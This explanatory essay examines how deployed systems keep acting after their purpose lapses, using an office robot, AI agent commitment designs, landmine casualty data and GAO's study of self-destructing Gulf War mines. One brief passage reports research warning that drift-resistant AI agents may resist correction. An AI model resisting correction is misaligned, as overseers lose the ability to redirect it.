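# When deployed systems outlive the context their objectives were set for

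## How a working system becomes harmful when its setting changes

Many machines and programs keep acting on their own long after someone switches them on. Examples include landmines, scheduled scripts, models that score loan applications, and AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools over many steps. Such a system can become harmful without any part of it breaking. If the situation its owner had in mind ends and nothing in the system detects this, it keeps running.

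On 13 November 2026 a landmine exploded on farmland in al-Huwaija, in the western Hama countryside of Syria, and a 27-year-old man working there lost a foot. Hadawe (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *Landmine explosion injures 27-year-old man while farming in Hama*, that the ousted government had left the mine behind. That government fell at the end of 2024, so its reason for the mine had been gone for almost two years, but the mine still exploded when disturbed.

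*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes a harmless case involving Alice, an office robot that a research consortium ran with language and vision models. The host of a meeting asked Alice, in the kitchen, to let him know when the consortium's manager arrived. He left the kitchen, the manager came, and the two men started talking. About ninety seconds later, the robot drove up and told the host that the manager, who was standing beside him, had arrived. The software had detected the event and completed the pending task. It had no record of why the host might want the message, and no rule for treating a conversation between the two men as a sign that he already knew. It also didn't check, just before speaking, whether the message still mattered.

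Programmers know a similar fault as "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks a condition that then changes before the program acts on the result. Khalastchi makes this comparison but adds that Alice would have done the right thing if the host had wanted a formal announcement, and that a robot should not silently cancel an explicit instruction because it has guessed at a purpose. Whether an action has gone stale therefore depends on the reasons behind it, which are usually not stored in the system.

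### Objectives, contexts and end conditions

An *objective* is what a system's builder or owner has set it to do, such as explode under pressure or announce a visitor. The *deployment context* is the set of conditions that made the objective worth pursuing when someone put the system to work. For a mine, these might be a war, an enemy likely to cross a certain field, and the absence of farmers. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) borrows the ecological term "niche" for something similar, an agent's environment together with its goals and constraints, and includes changing goals in its list of features of human life.

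An *end condition* is a stated time, event or state at which the system must stop. *Context-stale behaviour* is action that still serves the objective as set, although the conditions that justified it no longer hold. An ordinary mine has no end condition. Alice had one, which was that the message had gone out, but she had none for the case where the host already knew.

Robotics has a term that applies to many of these cases. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) calls a mission outdated when its objectives have been achieved, have become impossible, or are no longer required. Its example is a robot ordered to inspect an area that another robot has already covered. Alice's errand was outdated because its likely aim had been achieved, and the Hama mine was outdated because nobody with a claim on the field wanted it there any more.

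A machine could detect some of these reasons more easily than others. A system with the right sensors can often detect on the spot that a goal has been achieved or has become impossible. Whether anyone still wants the result depends on decisions people make elsewhere. A camera on the field at al-Huwaija would have shown a man at work, but not who governed in Damascus.

Older research on artificial agents has the same gap. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque set out to specify when an agent may drop a goal. By their definition, an agent keeps a "persistent goal" until it believes either that the goal has come true or that it never will. They also allowed for dropping a goal for other reasons, which would include the agent's owner changing her mind, but as *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out, they did not analyse those reasons further.

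Later designs turned the choice into a setting, the commitment strategy:

- Under *blind commitment*, the default in the agent language that *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes, an agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal achieved, unless a special "drop" action removes it.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives up on what it believes impossible.
- An *open-minded* agent gives up, in addition, when the goal has stopped mattering.

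*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of how these older mechanisms relate to current language-model agents, finds that a task field in a modern agent does not itself include a rule for when to drop the task. The surrounding software has to record why the commitment is still active and which event permits someone to suspend or abandon it. A to-do list with neither record works much like blind commitment, even if the model reading it could work out the missing information when asked.

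Practising roboticists do not seem very worried about this. Rostamnia and colleagues surveyed 46 of them, and although ratings were high for every kind of adaptation, some comments treated changes of mission as less pressing because they usually happen at a higher level of planning. One respondent said that people in industry typically shut the robot down and restart it when something changes. This works well when a person is standing next to the robot.

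### Three failures that look similar

Some objectives are bad from the start. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, and gave several of them nonsensical requests. One agent set an air conditioner to 160°F as instructed. Another, asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, sorted the results by date and kept scrolling, although YouTube has existed only since 2005. A better instruction or an agent more willing to object would have prevented these failures. An end condition tied to a change in the world would not have helped, because no such change caused them.

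A malfunction is different because some component no longer works as expected. The usual remedies for malfunction (sturdier parts, automatic restarts, backup power) keep a system running, which makes things worse when its purpose has ended. For example, a well-made mine whose fuze and explosive resist damp for thirty years can still explode long after the war is over.

In goal drift, an agent moves away from an objective that is still valid, which is nearly the reverse of context-stale behaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that most of the newer models they tested resisted direct pressure to drift. They cautioned that drift-resistant agents raise other concerns, including that they may resist correction. Training an agent to hold to its original instruction could worsen the problem of lapsed instructions.

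An outdated objective is not always easy to distinguish from outdated information. Rostamnia and colleagues use "knowledge drift" for the case where a robot's information has gone out of date, as when its map marks a blocked corridor as free. A hospital robot with that map may be carrying medicine that a ward still needs. Its objective is still appropriate, and it can correct its information by checking the corridor again.

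### A simple model of the harm

How much damage a leftover system can be expected to do depends on three quantities, multiplied together and added up over time:

**Expected harm = sum over all periods *t* of *N(t)* × *E(t)* × *p(t)***

*N(t)* is the number of units still active in period *t*, *E(t)* is the number of people or assets exposed to them, and *p(t)* is the chance that one exposed person sets off one unit during that period. Their product is the expected number of triggerings. Multiplying this by the average damage per triggering gives the expected injuries or financial losses. The formula does not account for a mine exploding only once, but this matters little while triggerings are rare compared with the number of mines.

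Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army lays a mine on the first day of a three-year war and the mine stays live for thirty years. Twenty-seven of those years, or 90%, come after the war. The share of the harm that comes after the war is even larger if people return to the land in peacetime. If ten times as many people use it then, each with the same chance of setting off the mine, the war contributes 3 × 1 = 3 units of expected harm and the peace 27 × 10 = 270, or about 99% of the total. Some of the wartime explosions would also have been successes from the army's point of view, but none of the later ones would be.

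If the mine instead expired after 30 days, and was laid on the first day of the war, the postwar share of its active life would drop from 90% to zero. Mines laid in the last month would still outlast the war, by 30 days at most. If an army laid mines at an even rate through all three years, about 1.4% of their combined active life would fall after the war, compared with 95% for thirty-year mines.

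Covering one spot for three years now takes 37 short-lived mines in succession instead of one long-lived mine. If one expiry mechanism in a hundred failed, and each failure left a mine as dangerous as the long-lived kind, the army would leave an average of 0.37 live mines per spot. That is fewer than the one left by a long-lived mine, but the improvement is much smaller than one would expect from the 1.4% figure. At a failure rate of about 2.7% (one in 37), both approaches would leave the same number of live mines. The reliability of the expiry mechanism therefore matters about as much as how long it is set to run, and anyone replacing one long-lived unit with many short-lived ones has to count the failures of all of them.

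People's exposure to mines can also rise faster than anyone can clear them. When a war stops, refugees return, farmers plough and builders dig. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in Syria rose by more than 50% in 2025 as civilians came back. Hadawe also reported that war remnants injured two people at a construction site elsewhere in Hama's countryside the day before the explosion at al-Huwaija. If exposure rose tenfold, as in the illustration, clearance teams would have to remove nine in ten mines just to keep the rate of harm at its wartime level.

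For software, the units are running copies, and the exposed assets are the accounts, files or machines those copies can reach. The chance of triggering may stay near zero for years and then jump because something changes elsewhere. The story of Alice is a joke because it involves one robot, one listener and a message that was harmless to hear twice.

### Three questions for every case

Whether a system stops in time depends on whether it can detect the change, whether someone can tell it about the change, and whether it stops if nobody does anything.

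To respond to a change in its setting, a system needs evidence of the change and a way for that evidence to affect its actions. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot that gathered objects from several tables onto one, then drove back to the first table to look again because enough time had passed that its earlier view could be out of date. This is encouraging, but the robot was rechecking a fact within its task, which is easier than rechecking whether anyone still wanted the tables cleared. Khalastchi thinks a current vision model might well recognise two people in conversation. But that helps only if the software runs the check at the moment of the announcement and lets the result change what the robot does.

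To stop a system, a person needs a working channel to it and has to know that the time has come. In *Long-running coding agents*, a programmer's account of supervising several agents at once, Hall (2026) notes that a display of all the agents helps find the one that is blocked on a question, but doesn't show whether that agent should still be working on the question. The person may also be gone. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) raises the case of an agent whose creator fully intends to monitor it but then dies or disappears.

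Even an instruction that reaches a system may arrive at a bad time. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) examines what happens when someone changes a robot's task midway, and distinguishes the robot's progress from its physical state. If the robot is already holding an object, a new destination preserves the work done so far, but a new object may require it to let go of the old one first. The effect of an order to stop presumably also depends on when it arrives, since a half-finished job can be worse than a finished one or one never started.

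The remaining question is whether the system stops if nobody does anything. This matters most when the owners are gone, because stopping this way doesn't require the system to detect a change or anyone to send a command. An ordinary mine can't detect that its setting has changed, receive a command to stop, or shut down on its own. The robot Alice did better, since its software accepted direct commands such as "stop" and sometimes let pending tasks lapse with time, but neither feature came into play in the ninety seconds that mattered.

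There are three ways to control when a deployment ends. *Expiry* means that the system stops at a preset condition, typically a date or a running time, without anyone having to act. *Recall* means that someone stops or removes the system, by sending a command or physically fetching it. *Renewal* means that the owner extends the time a system may run, which only makes sense if the system would otherwise expire. If the owner disappears, a system that depends on recall keeps running indefinitely, while one that needs renewal every 30 days stops within 30 days, provided that the stopping mechanism works and nobody has automated the renewals.

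A timer is a crude substitute for noticing that a war has ended, however, because the war may end on the second day or go on for years. Khalastchi wants designers to name the events that justify completing, cancelling or expiring a task, and warns that simply timing out every task risks dropping an obligation that still matters. The choice between recall and renewal therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. If a minefield lapses too early, the army can close the gap in its defences by laying more mines, but if it fails to lapse, it maims farmers for decades. For a smoke alarm, lapsing is the worse mistake, and an owner who forgot to renew one would rather it kept working.

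## Landmines after wars end

A landmine is about the simplest machine that can act unsupervised. In a typical buried blast mine, a person's weight pushes down a plate, the plate releases a spring-loaded pin, and the pin strikes a small detonator that sets off the main charge. Other designs use a tripwire. Antipersonnel mines react to a person, and antivehicle mines to something heavier, such as a truck. Many types need no battery because the spring and the explosive hold all the energy required, so they have no part that runs down on a predictable schedule.

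A pressure mine responds only to the force on its plate. A farmer weighs about as much as a soldier, so either can set it off, before or after a ceasefire. An army can target a mine only by choosing where to bury it, based on a guess about who will walk there. That guess may be right while the front runs through a field, but after the war other people use the field.

### Casualties in 2025

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*, with casualty records going back to 1999. According to its 2026 edition, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. That was 10% more than in 2024 and the highest figure since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the demining charity MAG (Mines Advisory Group).

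The explosions killed at least 1,955 people and injured 4,930, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties of known status, and children made up half of the civilians of known age. Ages are often missing. In the 2024 data, researchers had no age group for 2,208 of 6,279 casualties, or about 35%.

Most of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar, which was at war throughout the year, and Syria, where the main war had already ended in December 2024. The figures up to 2024 in this table come from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025), and those for 2025 come from ABC News.

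| Year | Myanmar | Syria | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 545 | 834 | 4,709 |
| 2023 | 1,003 | 933 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 2,029 | 1,015 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 1,891 | 1,602 | 6,929 |

In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines widely, and almost two thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. In *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Human Rights Watch reported that the junta had planted mines in homes, villages and farms during 2024. If soldiers laid a mine last month in a war they are still fighting, its objective is still current. One can object to that objective, or to a weapon that cannot tell a villager from a fighter, but disarming every mine on the day of a peace agreement would not help someone who steps on one during the war. Some mines' objectives are presumably out of date already, because the front has moved or the unit that laid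 them has left, but the casualty figures don't separate these mines from the rest.

Syria's casualty count rose by 58% in the first year after the government fell. The United Nations humanitarian office recorded 463 casualties, a third of them children, between December 2024 and the end of February 2025. That is about 154 a month, compared with an average of 85 in 2024. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote *Landmine Monitor 2026*, called it "a post-war crisis" and attributed the increase to people returning home.

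In terms of the model in the previous section, *E*, the number of people exposed, rose sharply while *N*, the number of live devices, stayed roughly the same. *N* was not exactly constant because an army that collapses also leaves ammunition in depots and positions, which adds to the dangerous objects within reach. Some of the rise may also reflect better counting, if aid workers and reporters could reach places that had been closed to them. But neither abandoned ammunition nor better counting seems likely to explain most of it, because the jump followed the returns so closely.

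### How the harm declines

Casualties continue long after a war ends. Afghanistan, where the war between the Taliban and the former government ended in 2021, recorded 624 in 2024. Its preliminary figure for 2025 was 497, according to *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2026). The same count includes casualties in Croatia, thirty years after its war, and in Cambodia, where civil war ended in the late 1990s. Cambodia was not among the nine countries with more than 100 casualties.

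Of these four countries, Syria has the most casualties, followed by Afghanistan, then Cambodia and Croatia, which matches how recent their wars are. The comparison can't show how quickly casualties decline after a war, because the countries also differ in population, in the number of mines laid, and in how many people must farm or forage on land that may be mined. It does suggest that the harm lasts for decades, even where the authorities have worked steadily to remove it.

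Clearance brings the number down by reducing *N*. Fences and warning signs reduce *E* by keeping people off the land. Risk education also reduces *E* this way, and it reduces *p* by teaching people not to touch what they find.

Croatia built a phone application that uses the owner's location to warn of nearby hazardous areas, and bakeries in Syria sold bread in bags printed with safety messages. In the Kurdistan region of Iraq, campaigns send text messages during the farming season and when seasonal rain may have unearthed buried explosives. The danger from the same mines can therefore change with the seasons.

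People who know about a suspected minefield often enter it anyway because they have no other land to farm or no safer route to school, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Five countries, including Cambodia and Afghanistan, identified casualties in 2024 who had received risk education before their accident. Without a figure for the accidents that education prevented, these cases can't show how well it works, but they do show that some risk remains, since education doesn't remove the mines as clearance does.

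New wars can push up the world casualty total while the harm from each old war declines. The total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to 4,709 in 2022 before climbing again, and *Landmine Monitor 2025* attributes the climb to recent contamination, especially in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines rose from 414 in 2021 to 1,540 in 2024, while improvised mines, which armed groups build themselves, caused 2,077.

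### How much of it is post-war

The 6,929 figure covers both mines and explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded artillery shells. A mine that explodes under a farmer has worked as designed, while a shell that fails to go off on impact and explodes years later in a child's hands has malfunctioned. In 2024 mines of all types caused 72% of the recorded casualties and explosive remnants about 24%, with the rest unidentified. The type of object also affects who gets hurt. Children, who sometimes mistake explosive remnants for toys, made up 75% of the 2024 casualties of known age group from remnants other than cluster munitions.

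Many casualties also go unrecorded, and how many depends on the source. The preliminary 2025 figure for Myanmar was only 745 because it relied solely on the UN children's agency. The final figure was two and a half times as high. A higher count is not necessarily more accurate, however. For Nigeria, the government reported 577 casualties, compared with a preliminary count of 296, but the government's total matched a UN dataset in which a third of the incidents were airstrikes and artillery fire.

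Close agreement between sources is also weak evidence that their counts are accurate. For Ukraine in 2024, the campaign counted 293 casualties and the UN human rights office counted 283. For Yemen, the campaign counted 265 and another project counted 260. The campaign thinks all of these counts are too low because the same shortage of data affects them all.

The age of the device is the most relevant fact for this topic, but it is often unknown. After an explosion, investigators frequently can't establish whether an improvised mine would have reacted to a person or only to a vehicle, let alone when someone buried it.

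Sorting casualties by country instead of by device still gives a rough estimate. Syria and Afghanistan, where the main war ended before 2025, had 2,099 casualties, or 30% of the world total. Myanmar and, by preliminary counts, Palestine, Nigeria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Colombia had about 47%. Armed conflict continued in all of these places for most or all of the year. The remaining 23% includes casualties from old contamination in countries such as Cambodia, Laos and Angola, casualties from current violence in the Sahel, and cases that researchers added after the preliminary count.

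The post-war share is therefore between 30% and 53%. The lower end looks more plausible, because Mali and Burkina Faso, which both have active insurgencies, had a combined 492 casualties in 2024 and probably account for a good part of the remainder. About a third is a fair estimate. If mines cause 72% of casualties in Syria and Afghanistan, as they do worldwide, then counting only mines lowers those two countries' share of the world total from 30% to about 22%. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds, and Syria may well have an unusual amount of abandoned ammunition.

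Mines left over from wars that have ended probably cause more than a thousand casualties a year, though these were probably a minority of the mine casualties recorded in 2025. Their number would fall the most if mines stopped working when wars ended.

### Clearance as late decommissioning

Ordinary landmines have no mechanism that disarms them when a war ends, so someone has to find and destroy each one. The people who do this are usually not from the army that laid the mines, and they often work many years later with poor records. In 2024, the known contaminated area grew in seven countries because surveyors found mined land that nobody had recorded.

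Much of the work is finding out where there are no mines. In a *non-technical survey*, teams interview residents and study records to decide whether a suspected area is dangerous, without sending deminers across it. Member states of the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,114.82 square kilometres of land in 2024, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) attributes 80% of that to non-technical survey. Human Rights Watch described the whole area as cleared and reported that the total had nearly tripled in a year, but the area released through clearance in the strict sense had fallen significantly. The method of release matters a great deal when estimating how many live mines are left.

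The figures for 2025 have a similar problem. *Landmine Monitor 2026* estimates that 22 member states cleared 388.3 square kilometres, 18% less than the year before. Mine Action Review, a separate research project, estimated only 162.88 square kilometres for the whole world, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Since the smaller number covers more countries, the two projects must be counting different things or accepting different evidence. Both estimate that clearance fell, with Mine Action Review putting the drop at more than 7%.

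Deminers destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines in 2025 by Mine Action Review's count, 12% fewer than the 131,190 reported for 2024 in MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025). If all of the 2025 mines came from the 162.88 square kilometres, deminers searched an average of about 1,400 square metres for each one. This helps explain the cost of mine action, on which governments and donors spent $1.1 billion in 2025, or roughly $9,500 per mine destroyed.

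That figure overstates the cost of removing a mine, because the same budget also pays for surveys, risk education, help for survivors and the disposal of other explosives. Clearance programmes received 75% of international funding in 2024. If the same share applied to all spending in 2025, the cost would be about $7,100 per mine. Most of that would still be spent on searching, so an army that kept accurate maps and handed them over would presumably save those who clear the mines later much of the cost.

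Total spending rose by about 5% in 2025, even though the United States, one of the largest donors, froze funding to the whole sector that year (UN News, 2025). However, donors increasingly favour a handful of countries with ongoing wars. Ukraine received 33% of all international funding in 2024, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or nothing. There are good reasons to help Ukraine, but this pattern makes money harder to find as a war recedes into the past, even though its mines remain.

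### The Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, requires governments that join to immediately stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear all mined areas under their control within ten. The treaty doesn't cover antivehicle or sea mines, but it does ban antipersonnel mines that destroy themselves, which a 1996 protocol allows.

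The duty to destroy stocks has worked well. By late 2025, 94 member states had completed it, destroying more than 55 million mines. At their 2025 pace, deminers would need more than 470 years to remove that many from the ground. Greece and Ukraine, whose deadlines passed in 2008 and 2010, are the only members still known to hold stocks they should have destroyed.

Governments have found the clearance deadline much harder to meet. The treaty lets them apply for extensions, so 26 of the 32 member states with current deadlines have been working on clearance for twenty years or more. Zimbabwe said in early 2023 that it would finish by December 2025, called that date "unattainable" in June 2024, and in March 2025 asked for five more years in its sixth extension request. It had doubled its rate of land release the year before, but said it expected a shortage of money and deminers. In 2014 the members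 set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but only five countries completed their clearance in the next decade.

The deadline has some use. Each extension request obliges a government to explain publicly what remains and how it will proceed. Oman completed its clearance in 2025, and Croatia then declared itself free of known minefields after almost thirty years of work. But a deadline for a government differs from an end condition built into a weapon, because the mines stay live when the government misses its date.

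### The withdrawals and the case for them

No country had left the treaty before 2025. Five countries on or near Russia's border have since withdrawn. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in what they might use to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a range of changes. Another reason for the decision was that the ban constrained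 only one side of a possible war, since Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

The treaty also makes it hard to leave during a war. A withdrawal takes six months and doesn't take effect if the country has entered an armed conflict in the meantime, so a government that thinks it might one day need mines has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, tried in July 2025 to "suspend" its obligations instead, which the treaty doesn't permit.

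The main weakness in the case for withdrawal is that the countries' own armed forces had recently advised otherwise. In January 2024, Latvia's military recommended staying in the treaty after a review. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines add only a little to other obstacles, do not work well against mechanised infantry, and compare poorly with more modern weapons. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could meet its military objectives without withdrawing. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Finland's government completed a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check what changed. The public record contains more military argument against the withdrawals than for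 them, though threat assessments can shift quickly and ministers may weigh deterrence differently from generals.

Kalniņš also objected on practical grounds that minefields would need monitoring day and night, which would take large numbers of people even in peacetime. Part of a mine's appeal is that it holds ground without anyone present. Guarding, fencing and mapping minefields well enough to protect civilians removes some of that advantage, but a government that doesn't do so is more likely to leave its farmers with the problem described above.

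Norwegian People's Aid, which runs clearance programmes and opposes the withdrawals, says Poland plans to acquire nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and Finland intends to produce one million from 2028. If Poland laid all of its mines, removing them at the 2025 global rate would take about 130 years. Poland may never lay most of them, and mines in storage are far cheaper to destroy than mines in the ground.

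## Self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War

A pressure mine can stay dangerous for decades because nothing in it runs down on a schedule. The United States also has mines designed to blow themselves up after a few hours or days or, if that fails, to go dead when their batteries run out. US forces scattered about 118,000 of these in the 1991 Gulf War, their largest combat use of such mines up to then. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Military Operations* (2002) compares the reliability that the Defense Department claimed for these mines with the number that a clearance company in Kuwait found had failed to destroy themselves.

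### Two ways to stop a mine

Almost all of the mines were Gators, which include antitank and antipersonnel types. An aircraft drops them in a bomb-shaped dispenser, which opens and scatters them over the ground. Artillery fired the rest, an antipersonnel type called ADAM and an antitank type called RAAM.

The mines can have different lifetimes, usually 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to the army's 1998 field manual, which GAO quotes, all of these types go through a similar sequence:

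1. At launch, each mine has to receive two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct timer.
2. A short countdown lets the mine come to rest and gives the aircraft or vehicle time to leave.
3. The mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up immediately.
4. A mine that passes stays active until something sets it off or its time runs out. It explodes after 80% to 100% of the chosen period, so a 4-hour mine may go off at any point from 3 hours and 12 minutes onwards.

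If the mine doesn't explode, its battery should run flat within 120 days of the drop.

A mine self-destructs by exploding at the end of a set time, which happens only if its timer, circuit and detonator all work. It self-deactivates when its battery runs out, because the fuze needs electricity to sense a target and fire the charge. Self-deactivation doesn't depend on any part working. A mine that arrives with a dead battery therefore won't destroy itself, but it shouldn't explode when someone trips its wire either.

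### The 1996 standard

Five years after the war, governments set minimum standards for such mines in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), which amended an older agreement on conventional weapons. Its technical annex limits failures in antipersonnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

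Together, the two limits determine how reliable the battery backup has to be. If self-destruct failures and backup failures are independent, the share of mines still working after 120 days is the product of the two failure rates. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, the backup can fail in at most 1% of mines to keep that share within the 0.1% limit. A manufacturer whose timers failed in only 2% of mines could meet the 0.1% limit with a backup that failed 5% of the time.

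The two features need to be independent because a single defect could otherwise defeat both. Suppose two mines in every thousand have a bad component that stops the timer and draws so little current that the battery lasts for years. That would leave twice the permitted number of mines live, even if all the others worked perfectly. A manufacturer that tested timers and batteries separately could miss this defect.

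Hand-laid antipersonnel mines must meet the same standard, unless the army keeps them in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, and clears the area before leaving.

The protocol sets no numerical limit for antitank mines delivered by aircraft or artillery. Article 6(3) requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism, with a battery backup, only "to the extent feasible". Its stated aim is that a mine should "no longer function as a mine when the mine no longer serves" its military purpose. In practice, whoever sets the timer to 48 hours is guessing how long that purpose will last.

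In 1991 some of the guesses about how long mines would be needed were too long. According to an army report, US units in the ground offensive drove into Gator minefields they didn't know about. The mines were meant to hinder Iraqi forces, and that purpose ended wherever American troops had to cross. But a mine with days left on its timer was still a danger to American vehicles. The report said the units were unaware of the minefields because the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them.

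The 1996 protocol requires armies to keep records that would have helped. For scattered mines, they must note the coordinates of the area, the number and type of mines, the date and time of delivery, and the self-destruct period. The last two are needed to work out when a minefield should have expired. After the fighting, armies must use the records to protect civilians and share them with the other side and the United Nations, although they may withhold some while either side's troops remain on the other's territory.

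### The duds in Kuwait

US forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the war and reported using 117,634. They dropped Gator mines around suspected launch sites for Iraqi Scud missiles, on Al Jaber airbase in Kuwait, and along the flanks of their own units. GAO found no evidence that the mines had destroyed any equipment, hurt any Iraqi soldier or limited the enemy's movements, though the records were poor.

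The Defense Department told GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time. That rate would have left about 12 duds from the whole war. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977 duds there.

The table compares CMS's count for its sector with the number of mines US forces reported using in the whole war. The figures come from GAO, and the percentages are calculated from them.

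| Mine type | Reported used | Duds found in one sector | Duds as share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.23% |
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM, antipersonnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM, antitank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |
| All except RAAM | 117,202 | 1,231 | 1.1% |

The RAAM figures can't all be right, because CMS found more dud RAAM mines than the total US forces said they had fired. Leaving out RAAM lowers the overall dud rate from 1.7% to 1.1%, still about 105 times the claimed rate. The ADAM figure also looks suspiciously high. For Gators alone, the dud rate is 0.9%, about 90 times the claimed rate.

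These percentages are probably too low for the whole war, because they leave out duds in the other six sectors and in Iraq. But multiplying them by seven would be a mistake, because the CMS sector included Al Jaber, where US aircraft had dropped concentrations of Gators, and marines had fired their artillery mines nearby.

Gator antipersonnel mines left duds at 13 times the rate of Gator antitank mines, even though both came out of the same bombs and landed in the same places. The antipersonnel mines may have been less reliable, or the clearance teams may have confused some mines with others.

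The army's own manual agrees better with CMS than with the Defense Department's claim. It says 2% to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct, which would mean 2,350 to 5,900 duds from the war. A later army study found dud rates above 7% for RAAM mines with short-duration fuzes and above 10% for those with long-duration fuzes. The manuals also warn that sand, snow, vegetation, slopes and hard surfaces make self-destructing mines less reliable.

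### A clean test record

The department's best evidence came from a proving ground, where it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years and found none live afterwards. The protocol's limit of one live mine in a thousand would have allowed 67, so this is strong evidence that the design can do much better than the limit. The tests can't rule out rates below one live mine in 22,000, because at that rate 67,000 tests would have about a 5% chance of producing no live mines.

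But a mine that isn't live can still be a dud. In tests of the Gator, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of those, 97% of the antitank mines and 95% of the antipersonnel mines armed. If those rates held in 1991, about 4,000 intact mines never armed. Most of these would probably not have self-destructed either, because the electronic signal that starts a mine's timer also helps to arm it. Arming failures alone could therefore account for more duds than CMS found.

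Tests of the Volcano, another system that scatters mines from trucks and helicopters, gave similar results. Of 564 mines, 66 failed in some way. Testers classed 24 of the failures as nonhazardous duds, which had not armed, and only one as a hazardous dud that could explode.

The clean test record is compatible with the thousands of duds in Kuwait because the department's tests measured how many mines remained live, while CMS counted everything it had to remove. The CMS count does, however, contradict the claim that 99.99% of the mines destroy themselves in the field.

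### The Defense Department's objections

In its reply to a draft of the report, the Department of Defense accused GAO of "assertions and speculations that are not based on fact". It said CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems, citing the RAAM count as an example. It also complained that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance, implied that American mines had hurt American troops, and relied on a single war.

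The RAAM objection is a good one, and GAO left the discrepancy unresolved. But at the claimed 99.99% rate, there would have been about 12 duds in the whole war, and CMS reported 1,046 Gator duds. Misidentification could explain the difference only if CMS staff were wrong about roughly 99% of those. About 150 of the company's more than 500 employees were retired US military bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid the company for the area it cleared, so it had no direct financial reason to inflate the count.

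Some Defense Department experts suggested to GAO that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported. That is possible, given the unrecorded missions, but it would not fully explain the number of duds found. Even if US forces had scattered all 2.2 million mines they took to the war, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have produced only about 220 duds.

GAO also replied that the department had offered no alternative data and had itself used CMS's figures in a study of the cost of adding self-destruct fuzes to other munitions. The department's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation in 1992 and judged its methods and records thorough and accurate.

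The department had a better case on casualties. Mines killed or injured 81 American service members. The military attributed 35 of these casualties to Iraqi mines and none to American mines, and it could not identify the mines in the other 46. GAO was right that American mines might have been involved in some casualties from unidentified explosions and that there was no way of knowing, but this isn't evidence that they were.

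Self-destructing mines also compare well with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs meant to explode on impact. CMS found about 118,000 duds from American cluster munitions in its sector, roughly 60 times the number of dud mines, and such duds caused 80 American casualties in the war. The raw counts exaggerate the difference in reliability, because US forces had fired millions of these small bombs. But the army estimated their overall dud rate at 8%, and they had no timer to destroy the ones that failed to explode. After the war, Defense Department reviews recommended adding one.

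### Why a dead mine still needs clearing

A mine with a flat battery no longer works as a mine, but it still contains explosive that may react to heat or a hard blow.

Former CMS employees told GAO that they had seen what they believed were Gator duds explode in Kuwait more than a year after the war, with no apparent trigger. They suspected that the desert heat had set them off. The batteries should have been dead for many months by then. If the employees identified the objects correctly, a mine can still explode after it loses the ability to detect a victim.

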